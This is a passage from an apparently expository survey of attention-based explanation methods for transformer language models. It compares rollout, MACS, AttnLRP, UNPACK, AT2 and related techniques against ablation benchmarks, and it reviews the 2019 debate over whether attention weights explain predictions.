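The additional layers made the rollout less specific, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. The coefficient roughly halved with each added layer, largely because rollout assumes that the residual connection, represented by the identity matrix, has a share of one half in each layer. If all rows of each attention table were identical, only the identity matrix would keep the positions apart, and its share would shrink to 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or 0.00000095, after 20 layers. With a residual share of 0.9 per layer, it would still be 0.12.

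Trained models had much less even rankings than untrained ones, so the ranking that remained was not arbitrary, but it was still a poor guide to the predictions. Rollout and a gradient-based method shared on average 50 to 78 percent of their top six variables, depending on depth, but their full rankings were almost uncorrelated. Biccari and colleagues did not test text, and attention tables in language models may differ more from row to row. An easy check is to compare the rollout rows of two unrelated positions. If they are nearly the same, neither explains anything specific to its position.

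### Why rollout favours early tokens in GPT-style models

Because of the causal mask, the first row of every attention table in a GPT-style model is (1, 0, 0, …), and so is the first row of the rollout. If all the rollout's rows become alike, they must all approach this one, which puts all the weight on the first token, whatever that token is.

The effect appears even if no head prefers any token. For a text of three tokens with even attention in every layer, standard rollout gives the last position these shares:

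| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| 12 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

Content can move from an earlier position to a later one but never back, so the first token reaches the last position by more routes than any other. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the exact shares for even attention. For n tokens, L layers and equal residual shares, the share of token j at the last position simplifies to

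$$\binom{n-1}{j-1}\sum_{m=j}^{n}(-1)^{m-j}\binom{n-j}{m-j}\left(\frac12+\frac1{2m}\right)^{L}$$

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a more general result for attention without residual connections. As layers are added, the first token's share approaches 1 exponentially fast for any text, if the model's learned matrices stay within certain bounds. This happens because softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so each layer passes on a little more of the early tokens. Sliding windows slow this but don't stop it. With a prefix mask, the weight gathers on the whole prefix instead of on the first token alone.

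Abnar and Zuidema had warned about this bias and advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can see before using their methods on such models. One way is to divide the rollout by the rollout that even attention would produce, as with column totals in a single layer. In deep models, though, even attention gives late tokens such a small share that the ratio becomes unstable.

### Measuring the residual share

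Real models depend on their first token far less than this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the predictions of ten models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, responded to small changes in the embedding at each position. Averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens, influence was typically greater at the beginning and end than in the middle.

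They traced the mismatch to the residual share. Instead of assuming one half, they calculated the share λ of the attention step in each layer from the lengths of the layer's input X, the attention output Y and their sum:

$$\lambda=\frac{\lVert X+Y\rVert+\lVert Y\rVert-\lVert X\rVert}{2\,\lVert X+Y\rVert}$$

If the input has length 10 and the attention output is perpendicular to it with length 2, their sum has length 10.2. λ is then 2.2 / 20.4, or about 0.11, whereas rollout would use 0.5.

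Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared each version's profile over positions with the measured profile. They calculated the difference as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that weight would have to move to turn one profile into the other.

| Residual connection in the rollout | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Fixed half share | 0.60 |
| Measured share in each layer | 0.09 |

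Standard rollout is thus hardly better than ignoring the residual connection. For the Qwen models, the tables already accounted for the value vectors, and the fixed half share still missed by 0.57 to 0.60, so correcting for values alone doesn't solve the problem. They also proved that any fixed share for attention, however small, puts all the weight on the first token if the model has enough layers.

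The measured share clearly improves descriptions of which positions matter on average, but it has not been shown to identify the words behind a single prediction. For some of the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the words' content from the attention tables and still matched the average profile, so a good match does not require information about the words.

### Finding the answer in a passage

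Deiseroth and colleagues compared rollout with their own method, AtMan, on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. AtMan multiplies the attention scores of one token by 0.1 in every head and layer and measures how much less likely the target answer becomes. They tested both methods on questions about paragraphs in which people had marked the answer.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 23.1 | 53.4 |
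| AtMan | 73.7 | 93.4 |

Precision is the percentage of a method's total score that falls on the marked answer. Recall is the average score of the answer's tokens as a percentage of the highest score in the text. Rollout did badly on both, but the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it. Deiseroth and colleagues appended the answer to the prompt and read the rows at the answer's tokens, but the model uses those rows to predict what comes next.

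In a test on images, rollout's precision was 43.6 and AtMan's was 65.5. Rollout gave large scores to the last two image patches. Deiseroth and colleagues suspected that the causal mask was responsible, though the theory predicts a bias towards the start of the sequence.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, abandoned the idea of following every route. Their method, MACS, uses only the row that predicts the next word, and looks for input tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. For each layer l and input token i, it takes the largest weight that any head gives the token, adds a floor, and multiplies the results across layers:

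$$C_i=\prod_{l}\left(0.8\,\max_h a^{l,h}_i+0.2\right)$$

The floor keeps a single layer with no attention from reducing the product to zero. Suppose one token's largest weights in three layers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another's are 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Their totals are equal, but with the floor applied, the first scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 and the second scores 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. MACS also takes any attention to words the model has already generated and spreads it evenly over the input, which made almost no difference in the tests.

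Lan and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in a short passage. The first column below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every answer token ranks above all other tokens. The second compares the effect of hiding the lowest-ranked tokens with that of hiding the highest-ranked ones, up to 20 percent of the passage. It is larger when the highest-ranked tokens matter more to the model's output.

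| Method | Finding the answer | Effect of hiding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP (propagates relevance backwards) | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout located the answer barely better than chance. MACS did about as well as AttnLRP, a much more complex method, and took fewer resources to run. Generating summaries of news articles took 16.1 GB of memory without computing an explanation, 18.0 GB with MACS, 24.1 GB with AttnLRP and 42.6 GB with rollout. Rollout ran out of memory on longer articles.

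The scores for finding the answer are inflated for methods that produce a new ranking with each generated word, because Lan and colleagues kept the ranking that best matched the correct answer. A user who doesn't know the answer can't make that choice. AtMan had only one ranking per answer, so it didn't have this advantage. The token-hiding test avoids the problem because it averages the scores over all generated words.

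MACS seems to owe its lead over rollout more to reading the predicting row directly in each layer, without routes through other positions, than to keeping the heads apart. When Lan and colleagues averaged the heads instead of taking the largest weight, the score fell only from 0.601 to 0.570. The benefit of direct reading is surprising because MACS treats a weight on a position in a late layer as a weight on the word there, an assumption that rollout was meant to replace. The assumption evidently works well enough for finding a marked answer in a passage, but it should work less well when the relevant content has moved to another position, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

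MACS rewards consistent attention, including attention to sinks. A start token that receives most of the weight in nearly every layer will have one of the highest scores. The tests scored only the passage's tokens, not special tokens or instructions, so they don't show how a MACS heat map of a whole prompt would look.

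## Combining attention with gradients or learned coefficients

The corrections described so far all try to repair attention weights. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should start with them. They argued that most work presenting attention as an explanation is meant to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most. Gradients and ablation address that question directly and usually cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one intermediate step. Researchers had even judged attention by its agreement with gradients, which raises the question of why they didn't use the gradients instead.

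The usual argument for attention weights is that they require almost no computation beyond the forward pass, the run through the layers that produces the output. Bastings and Filippova answered that a gradient needs only one line of code and one backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse. Their answer is less convincing for ablation, because leave-one-out needs a forward pass for every word. Attention weights would therefore be useful if they could predict the results of ablation with much less computation.

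The gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding measures how sensitive the output is to that word, and multiplying the gradient by the embedding estimates the word's contribution. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, which helps when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output equals x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but its average between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying that average by the input of 2 gives the full contribution of 1.

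Bastings and Filippova did not object to studying what attention heads do, and they accepted that attention may help other users with other goals. They also conceded that any list of word scores explains a deep model only in a very narrow sense.

### How a weight relates to a gradient and an ablation

For a model with one attention head and no further layers, we can calculate exactly how the weights, the gradients and ablation differ. Let u<sub>i</sub> be the output the model would give if token i had all the weight, which we can call the token's vote. The output is then the weighted average of the votes, f = Σα<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>. Hiding token i lets the other weights grow until they sum to one again, so the output changes by

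$$f-f_{\setminus i}=\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(u_i-f)$$

For a token other than the attending one, with embedding x<sub>i</sub> and attention score s<sub>i</sub>, the input gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\alpha_i\left(\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}+(u_i-f)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

Both formulas contain the attention weight, which is why it carries some information about importance. Both also contain the vote, which the weight leaves out. Here are the weights for "the cat slept" again, with made-up votes:

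| Token | Weight | Vote | Weight × vote | Effect of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 | −0.62 |
| slept | 0.245 | 3 | 0.735 | 0.55 |
| the | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 | −0.23 |

The output is 1.31. "Cat" has the largest weight and a positive vote, but hiding it raises the output to 1.93 because most of its weight passes to "slept". LIME roughly averages such effects over copies of the text that are missing other words too.

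In a real transformer, a token has no single contribution to the output, because later layers transform whatever a head passes on. Some methods estimate the contribution from gradients, and others fit coefficients to ablation results.

### Multiplying weights by gradients

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of a chosen output with respect to that weight. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, write the version that averages over all L layers and H heads as

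$$M=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}A^{l,h}\circ\max\left(0,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{l,h}}\right)$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries of the two tables. In the one-layer example, the derivative is the vote, so "cat" scores 0.665, "slept" 0.735 and "the" 0. Setting negative gradients to zero keeps only the words that support the output and discards those that oppose it.

The transformers library makes this easy to calculate for the next token of a GPT-style model:

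```python
outputs = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
answer = outputs.logits[0, -1, answer_id]       # score of the chosen token
grads = torch.autograd.grad(answer, outputs.attentions)
M = sum((A * G.clamp(min=0))[0].mean(dim=0)
        for A, G in zip(outputs.attentions, grads)) / len(grads)
scores = M[-1]                                  # row that predicts the answer
```

Gradient-weighted attention scores depend on the chosen answer, unlike rollout scores. The method needs every full attention table and a gradient table of the same size for each, which rules it out for very long texts. Averaging the layers also ignores influence that passes through other positions. Some versions instead multiply the gradient-weighted tables together, as rollout does with its attention tables.

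Eggen and colleagues also divide M among the words using Shapley values. In one of their three versions, the value of a set of words is the sum of those words' entries in the classification token's row. Each word's Shapley value is then its own entry, so reading the row directly gives the same result.

The derivative ignores that the weights must sum to one, which is why "cat" has a positive score in the example even though hiding it raises the output.

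### PageRank on the weighted tables

*Generalized Attention Flow* used gradient-weighted tables as the capacities in a maximum-flow calculation. *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) replaced maximum flow with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Its graph has one node for each token at the input and after each layer. A six-layer model gives 6 × 7 = 42 nodes for "It is cute.", which has six tokens including the special ones.

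Averaging the gradient-weighted tables over heads gives the strengths of the links between neighbouring layers. An imaginary walker follows a link 85 percent of the time, choosing stronger links more often, and otherwise jumps to a random node. A token's score is the share of time the walker spends at that token's nodes.

Azarkhalili and colleagues' algorithm stores each link in both directions with the same strength, although they present the method as following the flow of information from layer to layer. Without the random jumps, a random walker on these links would visit each node in proportion to the total strength of its links. The scores may therefore be close to the sum of each token's gradient-weighted attention.

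They tested BERT on five classification tasks, masking between 10 and 90 percent of each text's highest-ranked tokens. The table gives the average fall in predicted probability for three of the tasks (a larger fall is better) and the average running time on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. IMDB contains longer film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Seconds |
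|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.9 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 1.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 3.9 |
| AttCAT (attention and token gradients) | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 3.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 4.5 |
| LIME | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.361 | 3.1 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.443 | 4.5 |
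| PageRank, weights × gradients | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 4.9 |

PageRank came first on four of the five tasks, though it led AttCAT by only 0.007 on SST-2. It scored 0.372 on that task with attention weights alone and 0.365 with gradients alone, so combining the two helps. Azarkhalili and colleagues conclude that methods using only attention consistently do worse than gradient methods, but rollout, which uses only attention, beat gradient-weighted attention on IMDB.

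Another test added 100 to 200 tokens of neutral sentences both before and after each film review. Of PageRank's top tokens, 71 percent fell within the original review, against 68 percent for AttCAT and 61 percent for raw attention. This result favours PageRank for long texts, although the test assumes that BERT itself ignores the added sentences.

The method doesn't yet work for GPT-style models. Azarkhalili and colleagues expect the causal mask to skew the scores heavily towards tokens at one end of the text, much as it distorts rollout.

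### Passing the output score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the input tokens. It works backwards through the network, splitting the relevance of each result among the numbers that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if the sum of 2, 3 and −1 has a relevance of 8, the three numbers receive 4, 6 and −2. The rules are meant to conserve the total, so that the input tokens' scores add up to the output score.

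Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values, a method now called CP-LRP. In the one-layer example, CP-LRP gives "cat" 0.665, "slept" 0.735 and "the" −0.09, which add up to the output of 1.31. For a positive film review, most methods in the paper highlighted "best" and "virtues", but last-layer attention also scored the name "eastwood" highly, while CP-LRP gave it much less relevance.

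AttnLRP, introduced in 2024, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the attention scores. If token i has attention score s<sub>i</sub> and its weight α<sub>i</sub> has relevance R<sub>i</sub>, the score receives

$$R(s_i)=s_i\left(R_i-\alpha_i\sum_j R_j\right)$$

AttnLRP divides the relevance of each attention score equally between the query and the key. Unlike CP-LRP, it can therefore assign relevance to a token for changing where the model attends.

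*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the equal split gives results that depend on how a calculation is written. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the whole 24.

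The softmax rule has a similar weakness because it multiplies by the score itself. In the example, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the rule passes −0.21 back to the score of "cat". Adding 100 to each score leaves the weights and output unchanged, but the rule would then pass back −10.5.

You et al. compared the methods against leave-one-out on BERT. The correlations below are averages over texts. The deletion gap compares removing the lowest-ranked tokens first with removing the highest-ranked ones first, and a larger gap is better.

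| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out on the short reviews but made almost no difference on IMDB. Most of the gain came from holding them constant in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in early ones. You and colleagues suggest that when attention is nearly even, the softmax rule spreads relevance evenly too. The rule also relies on the effect of tiny changes, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole token.

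Leave-one-out had a smaller deletion gap than either method, by a wide margin on IMDB. It undervalues words that provide overlapping evidence, so a method can agree with it and still miss words that matter. Integrated gradients agreed with leave-one-out no better than chance, which also weakens the case for gradients as the obvious replacement for attention, even though the method did well in Azarkhalili and colleagues' test.

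In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) also object that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore information about each token's position, so they do not conserve total relevance as intended.

### Following credit without gradients

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose UNPACK in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. It also divides up the output but uses only values from one forward pass. It starts from what each head and feed-forward part adds to the score of the predicted token. It then divides a head's credit among the positions the head attends to, according to how far each position's weighted vector points in the direction of the output. This division closely resembles the contribution weights of Cunningham and Cirone. With the contributions calculated earlier for "the cat slept", a credit of 2 would be split into −0.22 for "cat", 1.64 for "slept" and 0.58 for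 "the".

UNPACK then divides each share equally among the query, key and value, and passes it back to the earlier components that produced them. It repeats this until all the credit reaches the input tokens. Using direction prevents the start token from dominating. When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weight alone, the start token ranked first in 32 percent of prompts from one task, but it never ranked first when they included direction.

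The methods were tested on GPT-2 small by blanking out tokens in order of importance in 300 sentences of 8 to 45 tokens. The deletion gap here is measured in units of probability.

| Method | Deletion gap | Sentences with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

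UNPACK performs about as well as Information Flow Routes, an older method whose scores are never negative and are the same for every possible answer. AttnLRP beats CP-LRP here, but CP-LRP did better when the two were judged against leave-one-out on BERT. The model and the test both differ, so neither result shows that one version is better in general.

The number that relevance propagation starts from also matters. GPT-2's raw scores for the next token are around −100, and only the differences between them affect its predictions. When Chen and colleagues passed the raw score backwards, AttnLRP had a positive gap on only 6 percent of sentences. Subtracting the average score over the vocabulary from the raw score solved this.

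Signed scores can show that a word works against an answer. Earlier research found that GPT-2 small, given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", detects the repeated name and suppresses it. Across 100 such prompts, UNPACK gave the repeated name's second occurrence 7.3 percent of the total positive credit for predicting that name, and the first occurrence 22.2 percent. In matched prompts with three different names, the name in the second occurrence's position got 23.9 percent for predicting itself.

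The credit UNPACK assigns still does not measure causal effect. Parts of the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt involved a repeated name, which Chen and colleagues could identify only by comparing matched prompts. The amount of computation needed after the forward pass also grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Learning how much each head counts

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fit the attention weights to the results of ablation. Their method, AT2, gives each head in each layer one coefficient θ. For a generated passage Y and a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, the score is

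$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{l,h}\;\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}\ \sum_{i\in s}a^{l,h}_{ti}$$

The inner part sums over columns and averages over rows as usual, using the row that predicts each generated token. Suppose one head gives source A a weight of 0.30 and source B 0.05, while another gives A 0.05 and B 0.50. Averaging the heads puts B ahead, 0.275 to 0.175. If the first head has a coefficient of 2 and the second has 0, A is ahead, 0.60 to 0.10.

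To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 examples and run 32 ablations on each, hiding a random half of the sources each time by blocking all attention to them. For each ablation, they add up the scores that the coefficients give the remaining sources to predict how likely the model is to produce the same passage. They train the coefficients so that these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the actual probabilities. The process takes about 64,000 forward passes but is needed only once per model.

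The AT2 paper tested the method on summaries and answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It also traced final answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model back to the model's written reasoning. One measure was how much the probability of a passage fell after removing its five highest-scoring sources. The other was how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations.

AT2 consistently beat input gradients and the plain average over heads on these measures. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to many ablations of each text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on tokens also worked for sentences.

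After training, scoring a text took less than half as long as a forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass. That time includes recalculating the needed rows when a fast backend hasn't stored them. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages also improved answers to questions that required combining two passages.

These results are the best reply to Bastings and Filippova's objection, because they show that attention can predict the effects of ablation with less compute than gradients. But the results depend on choosing the right heads, and some of the information comes from the ablations used in training. AT2 was also trained and tested on the same kind of intervention, and its scores are additive, so it can't represent two sentences that each make the other unnecessary.

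### Learning from words that people marked

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) presents ExpNet, a method trained on human judgement instead of ablation. For each token, ExpNet takes two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from the classification token to that token and one in the other direction. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 weights into a probability that the token is important.

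People labelled the training texts for hate speech, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled those for film reviews and grammatical errors. People labelled all the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that are marked.

| Test task | ExpNet | Best other method | Raw attention |
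|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.327 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.353 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.362 |

ExpNet's lead on grammatical errors is partly due to the cutoff. The other methods each had to mark 15 tokens. They found 88 to 100 percent of the words they should have marked, but only about a fifth of what they marked was correct, so they were evidently marking almost whole sentences. On a ranking measure that needs no cutoff, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

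ExpNet explained about 14 texts per second, compared with 19 for raw attention, 3 for relevance propagation and 0.12 for LIME. However, its scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. For hate speech, a version using only the last-layer weights from each word to the classification token scored 0.503, higher than the full method. Those weights can't affect BERT's prediction, because they change only the vectors at the words' positions, and the classifier reads only the classification token's vector.

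### Choosing a method

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, who score the internal parts of a model instead of words, find no method clearly best for every use. Interventions measure causal effects but need a forward pass for each part. Gradients score everything in one backward pass but can miss parts that matter. The same trade-off applies to words:

| What is available | Reasonable choice | Extra cost per text |
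|---|---|---|
| One forward pass, no training | MACS or UNPACK | No backward pass |
| One forward pass, trained coefficients | AT2 | Under half a forward pass |
| Gradients | AttnLRP or CP-LRP | One backward pass |
| Ablations, a few suspected words or passages | Hide each one | One forward pass each |
| Ablations, many possible sources | Linear model of random ablations | 32 to 256 forward passes |

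Among methods that need only one forward pass and no training, a plain average over heads is the riskiest, since it works for some models and fails badly for others. MACS has worked well for finding answers in passages with Llama 3.1 8B. UNPACK is worth trying when it matters whether a word supports or opposes the answer, though the evidence for its word scores comes mainly from a small model.

AT2 is the best choice for explaining many texts from one model. Compared with running 32 ablations per text, it takes less total compute, including training, after about 2,000 texts. For fewer texts, fitting a separate model to each one takes less compute and follows that text more closely.

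Among gradient-based methods, relevance propagation has better support than integrated gradients or gradient-weighted attention alone. Whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP does better depends on the model and the test, so it makes sense to run both on a sample of texts and compare them with ablation. For a BERT-style classifier, AttCAT and PageRank are also good candidates. ExpNet suits an interface that should highlight the words a person would highlight, but not an investigation of why a model made a mistake.

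When a decision depends on one explanation, it is worth running a few extra forward passes with the highest-scoring words hidden, first one at a time and then together. Hiding them together can reveal words that are redundant with each other, and hiding an equal number of low-scoring words gives a baseline.

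## Whether different weights would give the same answer

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its attention weights by changing the weights and leaving the text as it is. Hiding a word instead tests whether the answer depends on that word. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative with most of its attention weight on "waste". If it gives the same answer after researchers move that weight to "was", the original weight is a poor explanation of the answer.

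The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019. Both sides in the dispute that followed used recurrent networks with one attention layer, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. These networks read each text in both directions and produced one vector per word. The attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, which a final layer turned into a prediction. Each text therefore had a single row of attention weights, with only the final layer between the weighted average and the prediction.

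### Comparing the weights with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words much as other measures of importance do. They ranked the words of each text by weight, by input gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if one reverses the other. A τ of 0.4 means they agree on 70 percent of pairs.

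For comparison, they also trained averaging models, in which the vector for each word depends on that word alone. Here are some of the average correlations with the attention weights:

| Task | Gradient, recurrent | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball (baseball texts) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Artificial stories, two facts needed | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
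| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records (no diabetes) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Across all tasks, the recurrent models' weights correlated with gradients at 0.08 to 0.47 and with leave-one-out at 0.05 to 0.44. The averaging models' weights correlated with gradients at 0.48 to 0.84.

Some of that difference is expected from the one-layer formulas, in which both measures contain the word's weight. In a recurrent model, removing a word also changes the vectors at other positions, and the word's weight doesn't reflect those changes. Jain and Wallace also suspected that the difference arises because the weights apply to vectors that already mix information from many words, while the heat map shows each weight on a single word.

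Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so the order of many irrelevant words can lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but noted that gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. If noise from irrelevant words were the only cause of attention's lower agreement, it should have affected all the comparisons.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a later and more basic objection, that agreement with another method is a good test only if that method is nearly perfect. Jain and Wallace didn't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. The low correlations they found are good evidence that the weights can't replace those measures in a recurrent model, but don't show which measure is right.

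### Shuffling the weights and searching for others

Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed, randomly shuffled the weights among them 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For one negative film review, where "waste" had a large weight, the median change was only 0.006. Across the tasks, they found many texts where a word had a large weight but shuffling made little difference to the prediction.

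They also searched for the most different weights that would keep the prediction. For the original weights α, new weights α̃ and prediction ŷ, the search was

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \left|\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)\right|\le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, 0.69, for weights that share no words. Changing (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.37. The search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. For the film review, it found weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 is certainly negative. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

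A little algebra shows why such weights are easy to find. In a two-way classifier of this design, the final layer in effect gives each word's vector a vote u<sub>i</sub>, and the prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\sum_i\alpha_iu_i$$

Suppose three words have votes of −5, −4.6 and −4.2. The prediction then stays between 0.007 and 0.015 whatever the attention weights are, because the recurrent network has made every vote negative before attention is applied. A heat map of the weights can't explain this prediction, because any other weights would have produced nearly the same one.

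If the votes are −4, 0 and 4, moving weight from one word to another usually changes the prediction a lot. The weights therefore matter here, but they aren't unique, because changes on several words can cancel and leave the prediction the same. Random shuffling helps to distinguish this case from one where the weights hardly matter, because in that case shuffles rarely change the prediction. If it takes a careful search to find other weights that give the same prediction, their existence is much weaker evidence that the weights hardly matter.

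Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in the record were strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction fell when those words lost their attention weight. Shuffled weights did not easily preserve the answer on the CNN questions either.

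### The case for the original weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. No trained model had produced these alternatives, so Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't consider them a rival account of how a model works. They also held that attention provides an explanation but not the only one, so finding another doesn't make it false.

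They were not surprised that the search succeeded. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. Because the prediction is one number, keeping it fixed takes one equation. Keeping the sum of the weights at one takes another, which leaves 177 directions in which the weights can change.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they trained the same network with all its attention weights fixed at equal values. The table gives the F1 scores.

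| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They dropped the last two tasks from their other tests, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Checking whether a task needs attention is sensible before drawing a heat map, but it tests the task more than the model. A network trained with attention may rely on its attention weights even if another network could do the same task without them. Testing a particular model requires replacing the weights in that model.

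*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) reports the effect of replacing the attention tables in pretrained transformers with constant ones, the same for every text. Performance fell by 8 percent on average and by no more than 20 percent. Replacing half of the tables caused no major drop in almost all cases, and models that performed better lost more when all their tables were replaced. A constant table can still favour certain positions, such as the previous word. But if a head works as well with a constant table, a reader can't learn from its weights what was special about a particular text.

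For their second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of the network from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that change alone. The weights varied surprisingly little on short film reviews but a lot on records of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records are therefore less remarkable than they look.

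### Using the weights in a simpler network

The third test checks whether the weights contain information that another model can use. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a small network that processes each word separately, then averages the results using weights supplied from outside. Since the network can't combine information across words itself, it does well only if the supplied weights favour useful words.

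| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights were more useful than equal weights on every task, and better than those the small network learned on its own, so they are clearly not arbitrary. The alternative weights in the last row were much worse, except on anemia, where they were also closer to the original weights.

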